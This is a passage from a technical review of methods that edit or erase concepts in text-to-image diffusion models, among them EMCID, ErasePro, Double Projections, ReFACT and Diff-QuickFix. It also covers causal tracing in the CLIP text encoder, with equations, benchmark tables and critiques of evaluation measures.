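| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.513 | −0.143 | 0.185 |
| Noise only | 0.518 | −0.204 | 0.157 |
| Both | 0.533 | −0.140 | 0.196 |

Adding the noise loss helps only slightly, and on its own it does more damage than the text loss. The gain is probably small partly because the padding gathers information from the same words as the end-of-sequence token, so an offset that corrects one tends to correct the other. Xiong and colleagues argue that UCE fails to correct the model's misreadings of little-known names because it ignores the denoising process. Their own ablation makes this doubtful, because EMCID performs only slightly worse when it ignores that process too.

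Unlike a text loss, the noise loss lets the user supply pictures when no phrase describes the destination well. The loss then compares the denoiser's prediction with the noise added to those pictures. Xiong and colleagues used this for six ImageNet classes that Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws wrongly from their names. Since the denoiser stays the same, this approach can work only for things the denoiser can draw when it receives suitable vectors.

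EMCID can also mix values. To balance the gender of doctors, it finds one value for "male doctor" and one for "female doctor" and writes their weighted mean. It then generates images, counts the women, adjusts the weights and repeats the edit.

### Writing many values at once

Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys from ordinary captions, those of $K_1$ the keys of the edited concepts, and those of $V_1$ their new values. The second stage minimizes

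$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert(\hat{W}-W)K_0\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\rVert^2,$$

and the solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \alpha\,(V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top\left[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\right]^{-1}.$$

Like the covariance matrix in ReFACT, $K_0K_0^\top$ limits how much the edit changes the outputs for ordinary text, here image captions. Diff-QuickFix instead uses a ridge penalty, which penalizes weight changes equally in all directions.

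For a single concept, EMCID's formula reduces to MEMIT's, with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so adjusting $\alpha$ doesn't make the edit more selective. In tests with 100 edits, Xiong and colleagues found that a higher $\alpha$ made the edits more successful but did more damage to other concepts. The scale of $K_0K_0^\top$ also matters in EMCID, because doubling $K_0K_0^\top$ has the same effect as doubling its weight $1-\alpha$. In ReFACT, the scale cancels. Xiong and colleagues fix the scale and adjust only $\alpha$, which is 0.5 by default.

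Solving for all the concepts together also keeps them from overwriting each other. Suppose two concepts have the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and need the changes $r_1$ and $r_2$, with a plain ridge penalty of 0.1 for simplicity. If we edit one after the other, toward fixed values, the first concept ends up with only $0.61r_1$, plus $0.55r_2$ from the second edit. If we solve for both at once, each concept receives 0.87 of its own change and 0.07 of the other's. Diff-QuickFix's formula can also solve for several concepts at once, because it sums over pairs. ReFACT inserts one value at a time, so its later edits can undo earlier ones.

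### From shallow blocks to deep ones

By default, EMCID edits the MLPs in layers 0 to 10 of the encoder's 12 layers. It edits them from shallow to deep because an edit to an early layer changes the keys that later layers receive. It skips the last layer because no attention follows its MLP. An offset at the last subject token in that layer could not affect the end-of-sequence vector, so the text loss would provide no gradient for the search.

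Xiong and colleagues tried every possible range of layers. Editing more layers made the edits more effective but damaged other concepts more, and layers 0 to 10 gave the best average. They edited only layers 7 to 10 for artists' styles, which they found easier to remove. The default edit, to layers 0 to 10, changes 11 matrices with about 26 million entries, or 2.6% of the parameters in the encoder and denoiser together. That is more than the 1.95% that TIME changes in the denoiser, so editing the text encoder doesn't always change fewer parameters.

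Editing more layers doesn't stop the edit from depending on particular words. After Xiong and colleagues erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model still produced *The Starry Night* from its title, and they had to erase the title as a separate concept. EMCID can't erase nudity at all, because too many different phrases lead to it. UCE can partly erase it, and the two edits are compatible. Xiong and colleagues replaced 50 ImageNet classes with EMCID and then removed nudity with UCE, which cut the number of nude images by 64%, compared with 65% for UCE alone. The loss of confidence on unedited classes rose from 0.11 to 0.15.

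### ErasePro: continuing into the denoiser

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, introduced ErasePro, which edits both the text encoder and the denoiser. In the text encoder, it changes the query, key and value matrices of the self-attention layers, starting with the first layer. It then changes the key and value matrices of the denoiser's cross-attention layers.

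At each matrix, let the columns of $X$ be the input vectors for the target concept and those of $Y$ the inputs for its replacement. ErasePro finds the smallest change to $W$ that makes the outputs match exactly:

$$\hat{W} = W + W(Y - X)(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

With one pair of vectors, this reduces to Diff-QuickFix's formula with $\lambda = 0$, so the match is exact, but the edit is no more selective than Diff-QuickFix's.

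Editing one matrix leaves the old word embedding in place, even when the match at that matrix is exact. ErasePro therefore runs the concept through the edited layer, collects the new inputs for the next layer, and solves again. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the distance and the angle between the target's vectors and the replacement's both shrink with depth. The weight changes shrink too, so cross-attention needs a smaller change than if the edit began there.

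They consider this an advantage because they believe image quality is more sensitive to changes in deep layers. To test this, they added a multiple of the identity matrix to the query, key and value matrices, either in the encoder's first self-attention block or in one cross-attention block of the denoiser. Changing the encoder made the images slightly worse, while changing the denoiser stopped the model from producing valid images. But this compares two different networks, not shallow and deep layers of the encoder. The change was also very crude. By their formula, the matrix added in the encoder was $0.2\sqrt{768}$, or about 5.5, times as large as the matrix it was added to.

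Chen and colleagues compared ErasePro with UCE on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used CLIP to check how many images generated from prompts for the target concept still showed it.

| Task | UCE | ErasePro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six objects and characters | 14.8% | 0% |
| Four artists' styles | 0% | 0% |
| "Naked" to "clothed" | 99% | 0% |

The 14.8% comes entirely from one of the six edits, "man" to "dog", where UCE failed on 88.5% of the images. For other concepts, the similarity between images before and after the edit was almost the same with both methods (0.750 for UCE and 0.755 for ErasePro in the object task). UCE ran without a list of concepts to preserve and might have scored higher on this measure with one.

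Chen and colleagues map "nudity" to the empty prompt, using a weak and a strong version of a modified algorithm, to handle prompts that suggest nudity without naming it. On 4,703 such prompts, a detector found 1,234 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 372 after UCE, 224 after the weak version and 180 after the strong one. The strong version also reduced image quality the most, with an FID on everyday captions of 29.64, compared with 26.06 for the original model, 27.94 for UCE and 27.33 for the weak version.

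None of these tests separates the encoder's contribution from the denoiser's. Chen and colleagues didn't run ErasePro on the encoder alone, or with the exact constraint but without the layer-by-layer procedure. Their results show that the combination can work well, but not how much the text-side edits would achieve alone.

### Double Projections: exact protection for a list

UCE takes a list of concepts to preserve, but it only adds their errors to the sum it minimizes, so a listed concept that resembles the target can still change. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns the list into a strict constraint.

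Their first projection chooses the replacement. The user names some safe concepts, whose vectors form the columns of $S$, and the method projects the target's vector $c$ onto the space they span:

$$c^* = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. This gives the mixture of safe concepts that is closest to the target, so the edit has less to change. In one test, replacing "church" with a mixture of "tower" and "factory" left 3% of the images recognizable as churches, compared with 12% for "factory" alone. With a single safe concept, as in the main experiments, the method skips this projection and uses the concept itself.

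The second projection protects the list. Let $P$ remove from any vector the part that lies in the span of the preserved vectors. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{W(c^* - c)\,(Pc)^\top}{|Pc|^2}.$$

A preserved vector has a dot product of zero with $Pc$, so its output doesn't change, while the target receives the full change.

Protecting the listed concepts can increase the edit's effect on unlisted ones. In the two-dimensional example used for ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix, the target is $(1, 0)$. If we preserve $(0.6, 0.8)$, the unlisted key $(0.6, -0.8)$ receives a dose of 1.2, compared with 0.545 under the ridge formula and 1.111 under ReFACT's. A short list spans only a few of 768 dimensions, so the side effects should usually be milder. But as the target gets closer to the span of the list, $|Pc|$ shrinks and the doses to unlisted keys can grow. If the target lies inside the span,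 no edit satisfies the constraint. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore protect only the main directions exactly and the rest approximately.

In Stable Diffusion, they edit the key and value matrices of the attention layers, as UCE does. This is a denoiser-side edit. Accuracy on the other classes still fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, although the constraint promises no change to the preserved vectors. Their supplement gives two reasons:

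- The encoder adds a position embedding to each word embedding. A preserved word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and the constraint covers only the vector it had when the user made the list.
- Self-attention mixes in the surrounding words, so "church" in "an image of a church" has a different vector from "church" alone.

In the supplement, the first effect is the sum $z = c + q$, where $q$ is the position embedding. This sum is the input to the encoder's first block, but 12 blocks transform it before the vectors reach the denoiser, so the two effects are hard to separate.

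### Editing the embedding layers

For FLUX, a newer generator, Zhang and colleagues edit "the embedding layers of our encoders". They argue in the supplement that preservation can be exact there, because the model adds position embeddings and applies self-attention only afterwards. A word listed for preservation would then keep its embedding in every prompt.

| Model and task | Place of the edit | Target still recognized: UCE | Target still recognized: Double Projections | Loss on other concepts: UCE | Loss on other concepts: Double Projections |
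| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, objects | Attention | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, styles | Attention | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| FLUX, objects | Embedding layers | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better preservation on FLUX to where the edit was made. They may be right, but the model also differed, and they tested neither an attention edit on FLUX nor an embedding edit on Stable Diffusion. Images of the other concepts still changed on FLUX. Their LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images, was 0.058 after Double Projections and 0.118 after UCE. If every word in those prompts had kept its embedding, the same starting noise should have produced the same images. Either the edit changed words that weren't on the list, or it acts at a later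 point than the supplement's argument assumes.

The paper doesn't specify which encoder or matrix it edits. Its formula multiplies a matrix by a word's vector, whereas a lookup table like CLIP's stores one row per token. Overwriting the row for "Gogh" would leave every other row unchanged, without any projection. But an edit to "ball" would affect both golf balls and tennis balls.

UCE had a related problem in Stable Diffusion, because its official code edits only the last token of a phrase. After an edit from "golf ball" to "sphere", a classifier still recognized golf balls in 56% of the images. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model treated the prompt as "golf sphere" and that "golf" was enough to make it generate golf balls. This can't fully explain UCE's failures on FLUX, where 63% of the images for the single word "church" still showed a church.

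Edits at CLIP's output end are less useful for image generation. *Erasing CLIP Memories* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applies its edit at CLIP's final projection, which maps texts and images into a shared space for comparison. The method computes a matrix that suppresses the directions of unwanted class names and applies it to the image features. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 82% to 0.4% for the unwanted classes and from 81% to 75% for the rest. The paper tests only classification. The edit wouldn't affect Stable Diffusion v1, whose denoiser uses the text encoder's 77 vectors without that projection.

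## Causal tracing: where the text encoder holds a concept

Diff-QuickFix edits the first self-attention layer of the text encoder because of an earlier experiment by Basu and colleagues. They corrupted a concept's name, restored one internal state at a time, and found only one state in the encoder, in that first layer, that could bring the concept back. Lee and colleagues later also chose the first block for their method, HiRM. But ReFACT works in nearly every block of the same encoder, including those where restoring a state did not bring the concept back.

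### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where Meng and colleagues used it to choose the layer for ROME. Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a caption such as "bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", they compare three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model generates an image as usual, and they save the output of each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the image loses the style.
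3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but replace one layer's output with the one from the clean run.

If the style returns, the restored state is a causal state. In the encoder, a state is one layer's output at one token position. There are 24 layers to try, an attention layer and an MLP in each of the 12 blocks. The denoiser has 70 layers, and there tracing restores a whole layer at every denoising step.

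| Attribute | Example caption | How they built the captions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | "photo of a vase in a room" | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | "airplane in the style of van gogh" | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Color | "a blue car" | 80 objects, 7 colors | 560 |
| Action | "A giraffe eating" | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

They also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects, but largely set these aside because the unedited model often gets them wrong. When the clean image doesn't match its caption, causal tracing has no correct result to restore.

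The score for each state is the CLIP score between the restored image and the caption. The effect of a restoration is the difference between this score and the corrupted image's score. But the corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so they can rank the layers by the restored score alone.

To set a CLIP score threshold for success, they had people judge whether each restored image was faithful to its caption, using 10 captions per attribute. They kept the states that passed for all 10 captions, averaged the CLIP score for each state, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set. A layer that falls just short of the threshold therefore counts the same as a layer with no effect.

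### One state in the encoder, many in the denoiser

For all four attributes, the only encoder state to pass was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. Basu and colleagues contrast this with language models, where Meng and colleagues had traced facts to MLPs in the middle layers.

A difference in method may partly explain the contrast. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain that tracing in language models usually restores several adjacent layers at once, such as five or ten, whereas Basu and colleagues restore one at a time. If several MLPs in CLIP each contribute a little to a concept, restoring them individually could miss them all.

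They must have copied only what the first attention layer adds to the vector at "Gogh", leaving the noisy word embedding in place. If they had copied the entire vector after that layer, the effect would have been the same as copying it after the first MLP, because an MLP doesn't move information between positions. The first MLP would then also be a causal state, like the attention layer, but it isn't.

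This agrees with how Diff-QuickFix works, since its edit also changes only what the layer adds. A clean attention output outweighs a noisy word embedding in the tracing experiment, and the attention output for "painting" outweighs the intact word embedding of "Gogh" in the edit. The edit is the harder test because the embedding of "Gogh" points to a particular painter, while random noise doesn't.

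In the denoiser, many layers passed the threshold, and which ones passed depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colors or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Basu and colleagues were surprised that most cross-attention layers were not causal, since the text enters the denoiser there. They conclude that the denoiser's knowledge is hard to edit because it is spread over many layers.

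This comparison with the encoder isn't quite fair, because each layer of the denoiser processes a half-finished image, and its output from the clean run probably already contains a rough version of the picture. Another test by Basu and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the whole text input with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and in their example images, restoring a single layer still brought the object back. The later layers had no usable text, so they must have taken the object from the restored output. The many causal states in the denoiser may therefore show only that many layers pass the picture along.

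### Larger and different encoders

Stable Diffusion v2.1 uses a larger CLIP text encoder, with 46 layers compared with 24 in v1.4. Basu and colleagues found the same causal state there, but show this only with example images. Restoring the first attention layer at the last subject token brought the concept back, but restoring the fourth or tenth did not. Editing the first layer with Diff-QuickFix also removed Van Gogh, Monet and the robot R2D2 in their examples.

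In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the same group (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the single causal state in v1.5 and v2.1. They found none in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They conclude that a single causal state arises only when a generator uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

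That is a broad conclusion to draw from two exceptions, and each may have a simpler explanation. SD-XL's denoiser uses the output of both encoders. If the restoration covered only one, the other would still have passed on the corrupted name, even if each encoder has its own causal state. Restoring the first attention layer of both encoders together would settle this.

T5 has no one-way mask, so every token can take in information from the whole prompt. According to Basu and colleagues, tokens after the last subject token also carry important information about the concept. They use this to explain why closed-form edits to DeepFloyd's denoiser failed when the edits mapped only the last subject token to its replacement. It could also explain why restoring that one position in the encoder was not enough.

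Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, kept the encoder's final vector for one token, replaced all the others with padding vectors, and checked whether the resulting image still showed the concept. In encoders with a one-way mask, the token that worked was consistently the last one in the name. In T5, it could be any token in the name. For example, T5's tokenizer splits "pelican" into three pieces, and only the middle one, "lic", produced the bird. Tracing the last subject token in T5 may therefore often restore the wrong position. But the experiment compares positions at the end of the encoder, so it can't confirm or refute the finding about the encoder's first layer.

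Tracing had failed in the newer generators, so Basu and colleagues instead gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers in the denoiser a different prompt, such as "a painting", while the other layers received the original prompt about Van Gogh. In every generator they tried, changing the prompt for a small group of layers was enough to remove a style, change an object or update a fact. In DeepFloyd, the group depended on the prompt, with one group controlling "The British Monarch" and another "The President of the United States". Five people compared 132 pairs of images and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their judgments.

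These are cross-attention layers, the type that mostly failed to restore concepts in 2023. So where a concept appears to be depends on the intervention as well as the model. More recent work has continued to study the denoiser. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measures how much each text token contributes to the image in each layer of a transformer denoiser. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the 2023 finding about the text encoder and calls the use of causal tracing in multimodal models "relatively limited".

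### Editing the other layers

Basu and colleagues checked whether the causal layer, the first self-attention layer, is also the right one to edit with Diff-QuickFix. Editing it lowered the CLIP score between the new images and the old concept, averaged over objects, styles and facts. The score stayed high when they edited any of the other 11 self-attention layers, so the method fails there.

Arad and colleagues chose the layer for ReFACT by trial instead of causal tracing. They tested ReFACT on the MLP in each layer from 0 to 10, using one validation set from the TIME dataset and one from their own dataset, RoAD, which covers both roles, such as the Prince of Wales, and the appearance of objects. The overall score in the table is what they call F1.

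| Edited MLP | Efficacy, TIME | Overall score, TIME | Overall score, RoAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.777 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.761 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.789 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.774 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.795 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.783 | 0.907 |
| 7 | 0.940 | 0.790 | **0.955** |
| 8 | 0.940 | 0.805 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 0.945 | **0.817** | 0.935 |
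| 10 | 0.990 | 0.816 | 0.934 |

On RoAD, efficacy was 1.000 in every layer except layer 10, where it was 0.996. Arad and colleagues chose layer 9 for TIME and layer 7 for RoAD. Both choices are uncertain. The RoAD validation set has only 10 edits, so a single edit that fails to carry over to related prompts can lower generalization by 10 percentage points, and on TIME, layers 9 and 10 are practically tied. The finding that efficacy is high in every layer does not depend on how the layers are ranked.

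They did not test the last MLP. No attention layer follows it, so ReFACT could not usefully edit it, and EMCID skips it for the same reason.

Although none of the encoder's MLPs is a causal state, ReFACT can replace a concept by editing any one of 11 of them. These results are compatible because tracing tests whether a layer's ordinary output is enough to restore a concept, while ReFACT tests whether any output from that layer, however unusual, can replace it. It is harder to explain why Diff-QuickFix fails in the later layers, where ReFACT succeeds.

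### Why ReFACT works where Diff-QuickFix fails

Neither paper tests this directly, so the explanations here are inferences. The most likely one is that the two methods find their new values differently. Each layer adds its output to the vector at a position, so after block $\ell$ the vector at "Gogh" is

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{j=0}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j),$$

where $e$ is the word embedding with its position vector, and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block $j$. Both methods change one term of this sum directly.

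Diff-QuickFix replaces the term with roughly what the same layer would add for the replacement concept. In the first attention layer, this changes $a_0$, and all later layers compute their outputs from the changed vector, so only $e$ still comes purely from "Van Gogh". If the edit changes $a_5$ instead, $e$ and the ten outputs of blocks 0 to 4 still come from "Van Gogh", and one ordinary term from "painting" has to counteract them.

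ReFACT doesn't have this problem because it searches for a value that makes the encoder's final output match the target. That value can be as long as necessary and can cancel the terms before it. EMCID also searches for its values, and it likewise works in the MLPs of the later layers.

The methods also edit different types of layer, which could matter. Two experiments would separate the effects. One would use ReFACT's search to find new outputs for the later attention layers, and the other would apply Diff-QuickFix's copying of ordinary outputs to the MLPs. If the way of finding the outputs is what matters, the first should succeed and the second should mostly fail.

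Another possible reason is that information about the concept has already spread to other tokens. By the middle of the encoder, the end-of-sequence token and the padding have taken in information from "Van Gogh" several times, and a later change at "Gogh" doesn't remove it. Results from Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this spread is considerable. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SD-XL, they found most of the meaning in one special token, which they call "[CLS]", and little in the tokens of the name. The special token is presumably the end-of-sequence token, since the one-way mask prevents the start marker from taking in anything from the prompt.

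But the spread alone can't explain the failures of Diff-QuickFix. When ReFACT edits the MLP in layer 10, only one attention layer is left to carry the change to later positions, yet efficacy is still 0.99 on TIME. So even at that depth, the last subject token can determine the final meaning if the new value is strong enough. The spread probably makes ordinary values too weak, and an optimized value can compensate.

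The penalty in Diff-QuickFix's formula may also contribute, because it weakens an edit more when the key is short. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an edit makes 91% of the intended change for a key of squared length 1, but only 50% for a key of squared length 0.1. If the keys in later layers are shorter and $\lambda$ was the same for every layer, the edits there were weaker. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer would rule out this explanation.

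### Does tracing favor the earliest layer?

The same sum suggests that the tracing experiment may favor the earliest layer. Restoring $a_0$ in the corrupted run leaves only the word embedding noisy, so all later layers receive a partly clean vector. Restoring $a_5$ instead leaves the embedding and ten other terms corrupted, and the later tokens have already taken in the noise. Because restoring the earliest layer undoes the corruption almost where it begins, it could have the largest effect in the experiment even if the later layers contribute most to turning a name into a picture.

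This would also make the agreement between tracing and Diff-QuickFix less impressive. Both methods insert one ordinary output into a sum of other terms, so both are most likely to work in the first layer, regardless of where the encoder "stores" the concept.

This account predicts a gradual decline with depth, with the first MLP nearly as good as the first attention layer, but Basu and colleagues report a single state. The threshold could explain this, since it turns any decline into a pass or a fail. The account also suggests an early layer should stand out in other generators, but none did in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. The cause could be restoring only one of SD-XL's two encoders, or the wrong token in DeepFloyd's T5, but it could also be a real peculiarity of CLIP.

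### Tracing and editing in language models

Researchers have examined the link between tracing and editing more thoroughly in language models. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J gets right. For each fact, they found the layers whose restoration brought back the right answer, then used ROME at different layers to replace the fact with a false one. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change in the layers where its tracing effect is large.

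The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well ROME could edit the fact there. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Most of that variation presumably comes from the last layer, since success was nearly uniform across the others.

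They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing effects never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The clearest link was in the task most similar to tracing, where they trained the model to give the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses.

To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. ReFACT's results fit this well, as expected for a method adapted from ROME. Diff-QuickFix works only at the location that tracing identifies, but it is not clearly an exception, because Basu and colleagues compared averages over many concepts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. In CLIP, tracing identifies the same state for every concept, so there is no way to test whether Diff-QuickFix would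 work in a different layer for a concept traced there.

Hase and colleagues also warn against using edits to confirm where a model holds information, because an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds nothing. By this reasoning, Diff-QuickFix's success in the first attention layer shows that the layer is a good place for that kind of edit, but it is much weaker evidence that the encoder holds its concepts there.

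### What early and late layers represent

Another way to study the encoder is to generate images from its intermediate vectors. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) stops the encoder after a given layer, applies its final normalization, and passes all the vectors to the denoiser. The paper does this after every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion v2.1 (CLIP) and DeepFloyd (T5).

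In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a color between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of colored objects only in the last few layers. Images from the early layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation, which Toker and colleagues call a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", one layer produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and the correct arrangement appeared only at the end. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8. Rarer animals appeared mostly in the top layers, often after images of a similar animal.

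In CLIP, by contrast, the first meaningful image of an animal already closely resembled the final one, and later layers mainly refined it. This fits the idea that a concept enters in one step better than DeepFloyd's gradual development does, and it may help explain why tracing found a single state only in generators whose only text encoder is CLIP. But the images came from only every fourth layer, so they can't show whether that step happens in the first layer.

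*Diffusion Lens* also shows only what the denoiser can recognize, and later encoder layers may be able to use information that the denoiser can't. The first attention layer might combine "Van" and "Gogh" into a vector that identifies the painter, and later layers might turn this into something the denoiser can draw. Restoring the first layer would then bring the style back, even though an image generated directly from that layer's output would not show it. If so, the first layer identifies the concept and later layers supply much of its content, but this is again an inference.

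Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to make doctors in generated images show one of six emotions on their faces, such as anger or surprise, editing one layer at a time. For each emotion, they generated 25 images of women and 25 of men. Editing early layers produced clearer expressions than editing deep ones, the opposite of what they found for most of their other edits. They conclude that the early layers encode emotions more strongly.

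By contrast, Toker and colleagues found that fine details such as facial features appear in the later layers, mainly in T5. Both findings could be true if an early edit affects the face more because more layers process it afterward. The early layers would then be a good place to introduce an emotion, but this would not show that the encoder holds emotions there.

ReFACT sometimes alters a celebrity's whole face when the edit should only add glasses. Arad and colleagues tried to prevent this by editing other layers, which helped only slightly or not at all. If different layers held different features of a person, choosing another layer should have helped more.

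## What the two methods' own tests found

In 2023, Arad and colleagues published the first tests of ReFACT, and Basu and colleagues published the first tests of Diff-QuickFix, both on Stable Diffusion v1.4. ReFACT succeeded at more edits than TIME and left more unrelated prompts unchanged. Diff-QuickFix removed up to 50 artists' styles at once. Some of these early results depend heavily on how success is measured. ReFACT did much worse when other researchers retested it with a stricter measure and harder unrelated prompts.

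### The TIME dataset and RoAD

Orgad and colleagues built the TIME dataset to test their own method. Each entry adds an attribute to what the model draws by default, such as changing "A dog" to "A green dog". The edit should change the images for five related prompts, such as "A puppy", but not for five unrelated ones, such as "A cat". They wrote 147 entries but kept only the 104 whose attribute the unedited model could draw when prompted for it. The scores therefore don't cover edits that add attributes the model draws badly.

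RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset, contains 100 edits that replace a whole person or object. Arad and colleagues used 10 to choose settings and 90 for the test. One edit changes "The Prince of Wales" from Charles to William. Four of its five related prompts put the prince somewhere new, such as a park or a carriage, and the other calls him the heir apparent. Its five unrelated prompts name people around him, including the Queen and Prince Harry.

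Each edit went into a fresh copy of the model, which then generated 25 images per prompt, each with a different random seed. A large CLIP model then chose which of two captions fitted each image better. For "The Prince of Wales in the park", the captions were "Prince Charles in the park" and "Prince William in the park".

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
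| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |
| TIME dataset | Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.67 |
| TIME dataset | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| TIME dataset | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |

On the TIME dataset, ReFACT is clearly more effective than TIME, but its specificity is only 3 points higher. Changing the CLIP model used to judge the results can make nearly as much difference. TIME's specificity is 20 points below the unedited model's when judged with the larger CLIP model, and 22 points below with the smaller one that Orgad and colleagues used.

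ReFACT loses 16 points of specificity on the TIME dataset but only 4 on RoAD. One likely reason is that the TIME test is more sensitive. A picture of a cat may fail if it just has a green tint, whereas a picture of Harry fails only if it looks more like William than Harry.

Some of the unrelated prompts in the TIME dataset also share words with the edit. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) introduced EmbEdit, which uses gradient descent to change only the word embeddings of the edited phrase, so a prompt without any of those words produces exactly the same image as before. Specificity on the TIME dataset still fell from 88.6% to 77.1%, and the whole loss must come from unrelated prompts that contain an edited word. For example, changing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" turned the ice in "a bucket of ice" red. The same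 edit with ReFACT did not affect the ice, probably because ReFACT takes its key from "cream", which isn't in that prompt.

### Why RoAD favors ReFACT

TIME pairs words that appear in both the source and the destination prompt, but "The President of the United States" and "Joe Biden" share no words, so Arad and colleagues had to adapt it. For roles, they used destination prompts such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For changes such as apple to avocado, they found no natural phrase of this kind and applied TIME only to the padding.

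TIME did poorly with these workarounds and sometimes stopped the model from producing coherent images, which raised its FID to 17.56. This shows that TIME is a poor choice for replacing whole people and objects, but not that all denoiser-side edits are. UCE would have been a fairer comparison because it can map a phrase to an unrelated one.

They also made TIME more like ReFACT to find out what accounts for the difference, using the ten validation edits.

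| Version of TIME | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the main test | 42% | 79% |
| Edits only the end-of-sequence vector | 17% | 96% |
| The same, with "Joe Biden" alone as the destination | 31% | 94% |

Every version generalized poorly, and Arad and colleagues conclude from this that ReFACT does better because it edits a different part of the model. But none of the versions used ReFACT's optimized value or covariance weighting, and either could explain the gap just as well.

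The table also shows why specificity means little without generalization. On the same ten edits, ReFACT had 94% specificity and 97% generalization. Two versions of TIME were at least as specific, but mainly because they changed so little, since an edit that did nothing would have had about 99% specificity.

### A stricter measure

The test compares each image with two captions, so an image of the president passes if it is closer to the Biden caption than to the Trump caption, even if it looks like neither man. Xiong and colleagues criticize the test because it does not measure how far the image has moved toward the target, and use an ImageNet classifier instead.

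The judge is a CLIP model, like the encoder that ReFACT edits. It has its own weights and receives only the image, so the edit can't affect it directly. But CLIP models learn from similar web captions and may share weaknesses. If the judge relies more on a suit and a flag than on a face, it could accept an edit that a person would reject.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, kept a CLIP judge but replaced the choice with a threshold:

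1. The unedited model generates 50 images from the target text, such as "Joe Biden in the park".
2. The CLIP scores between these images and that text give a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. An image from the edited model passes if its score with the target text is at least $\mu - 2\sigma$.

They chose this cutoff by having a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, identify the person in images from ReFACT's edits on RoAD. The threshold matched Qwen-VL-Max's answers better than the forced choice did, and comparisons with a second model and human labels showed the same pattern.

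For unrelated prompts, the target text is the prompt itself. A picture generated from "Prince Harry" must match that prompt about as well as the unedited model's pictures do, so a badly degraded picture can now fail. The unedited model passes 95% to 97% of the time, as expected with a cutoff two standard deviations below the mean.

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
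| RoAD | Unedited | 2.9% | 14.1% | 96.0% |
| RoAD | TIME | 28.8% | 37.4% | 82.6% |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 39.1% | 53.5% | 88.9% |
| RoAD | EMCID | 85.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| TIME dataset | Unedited | 25.8% | 50.9% | 95.2% |
| TIME dataset | TIME | 84.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
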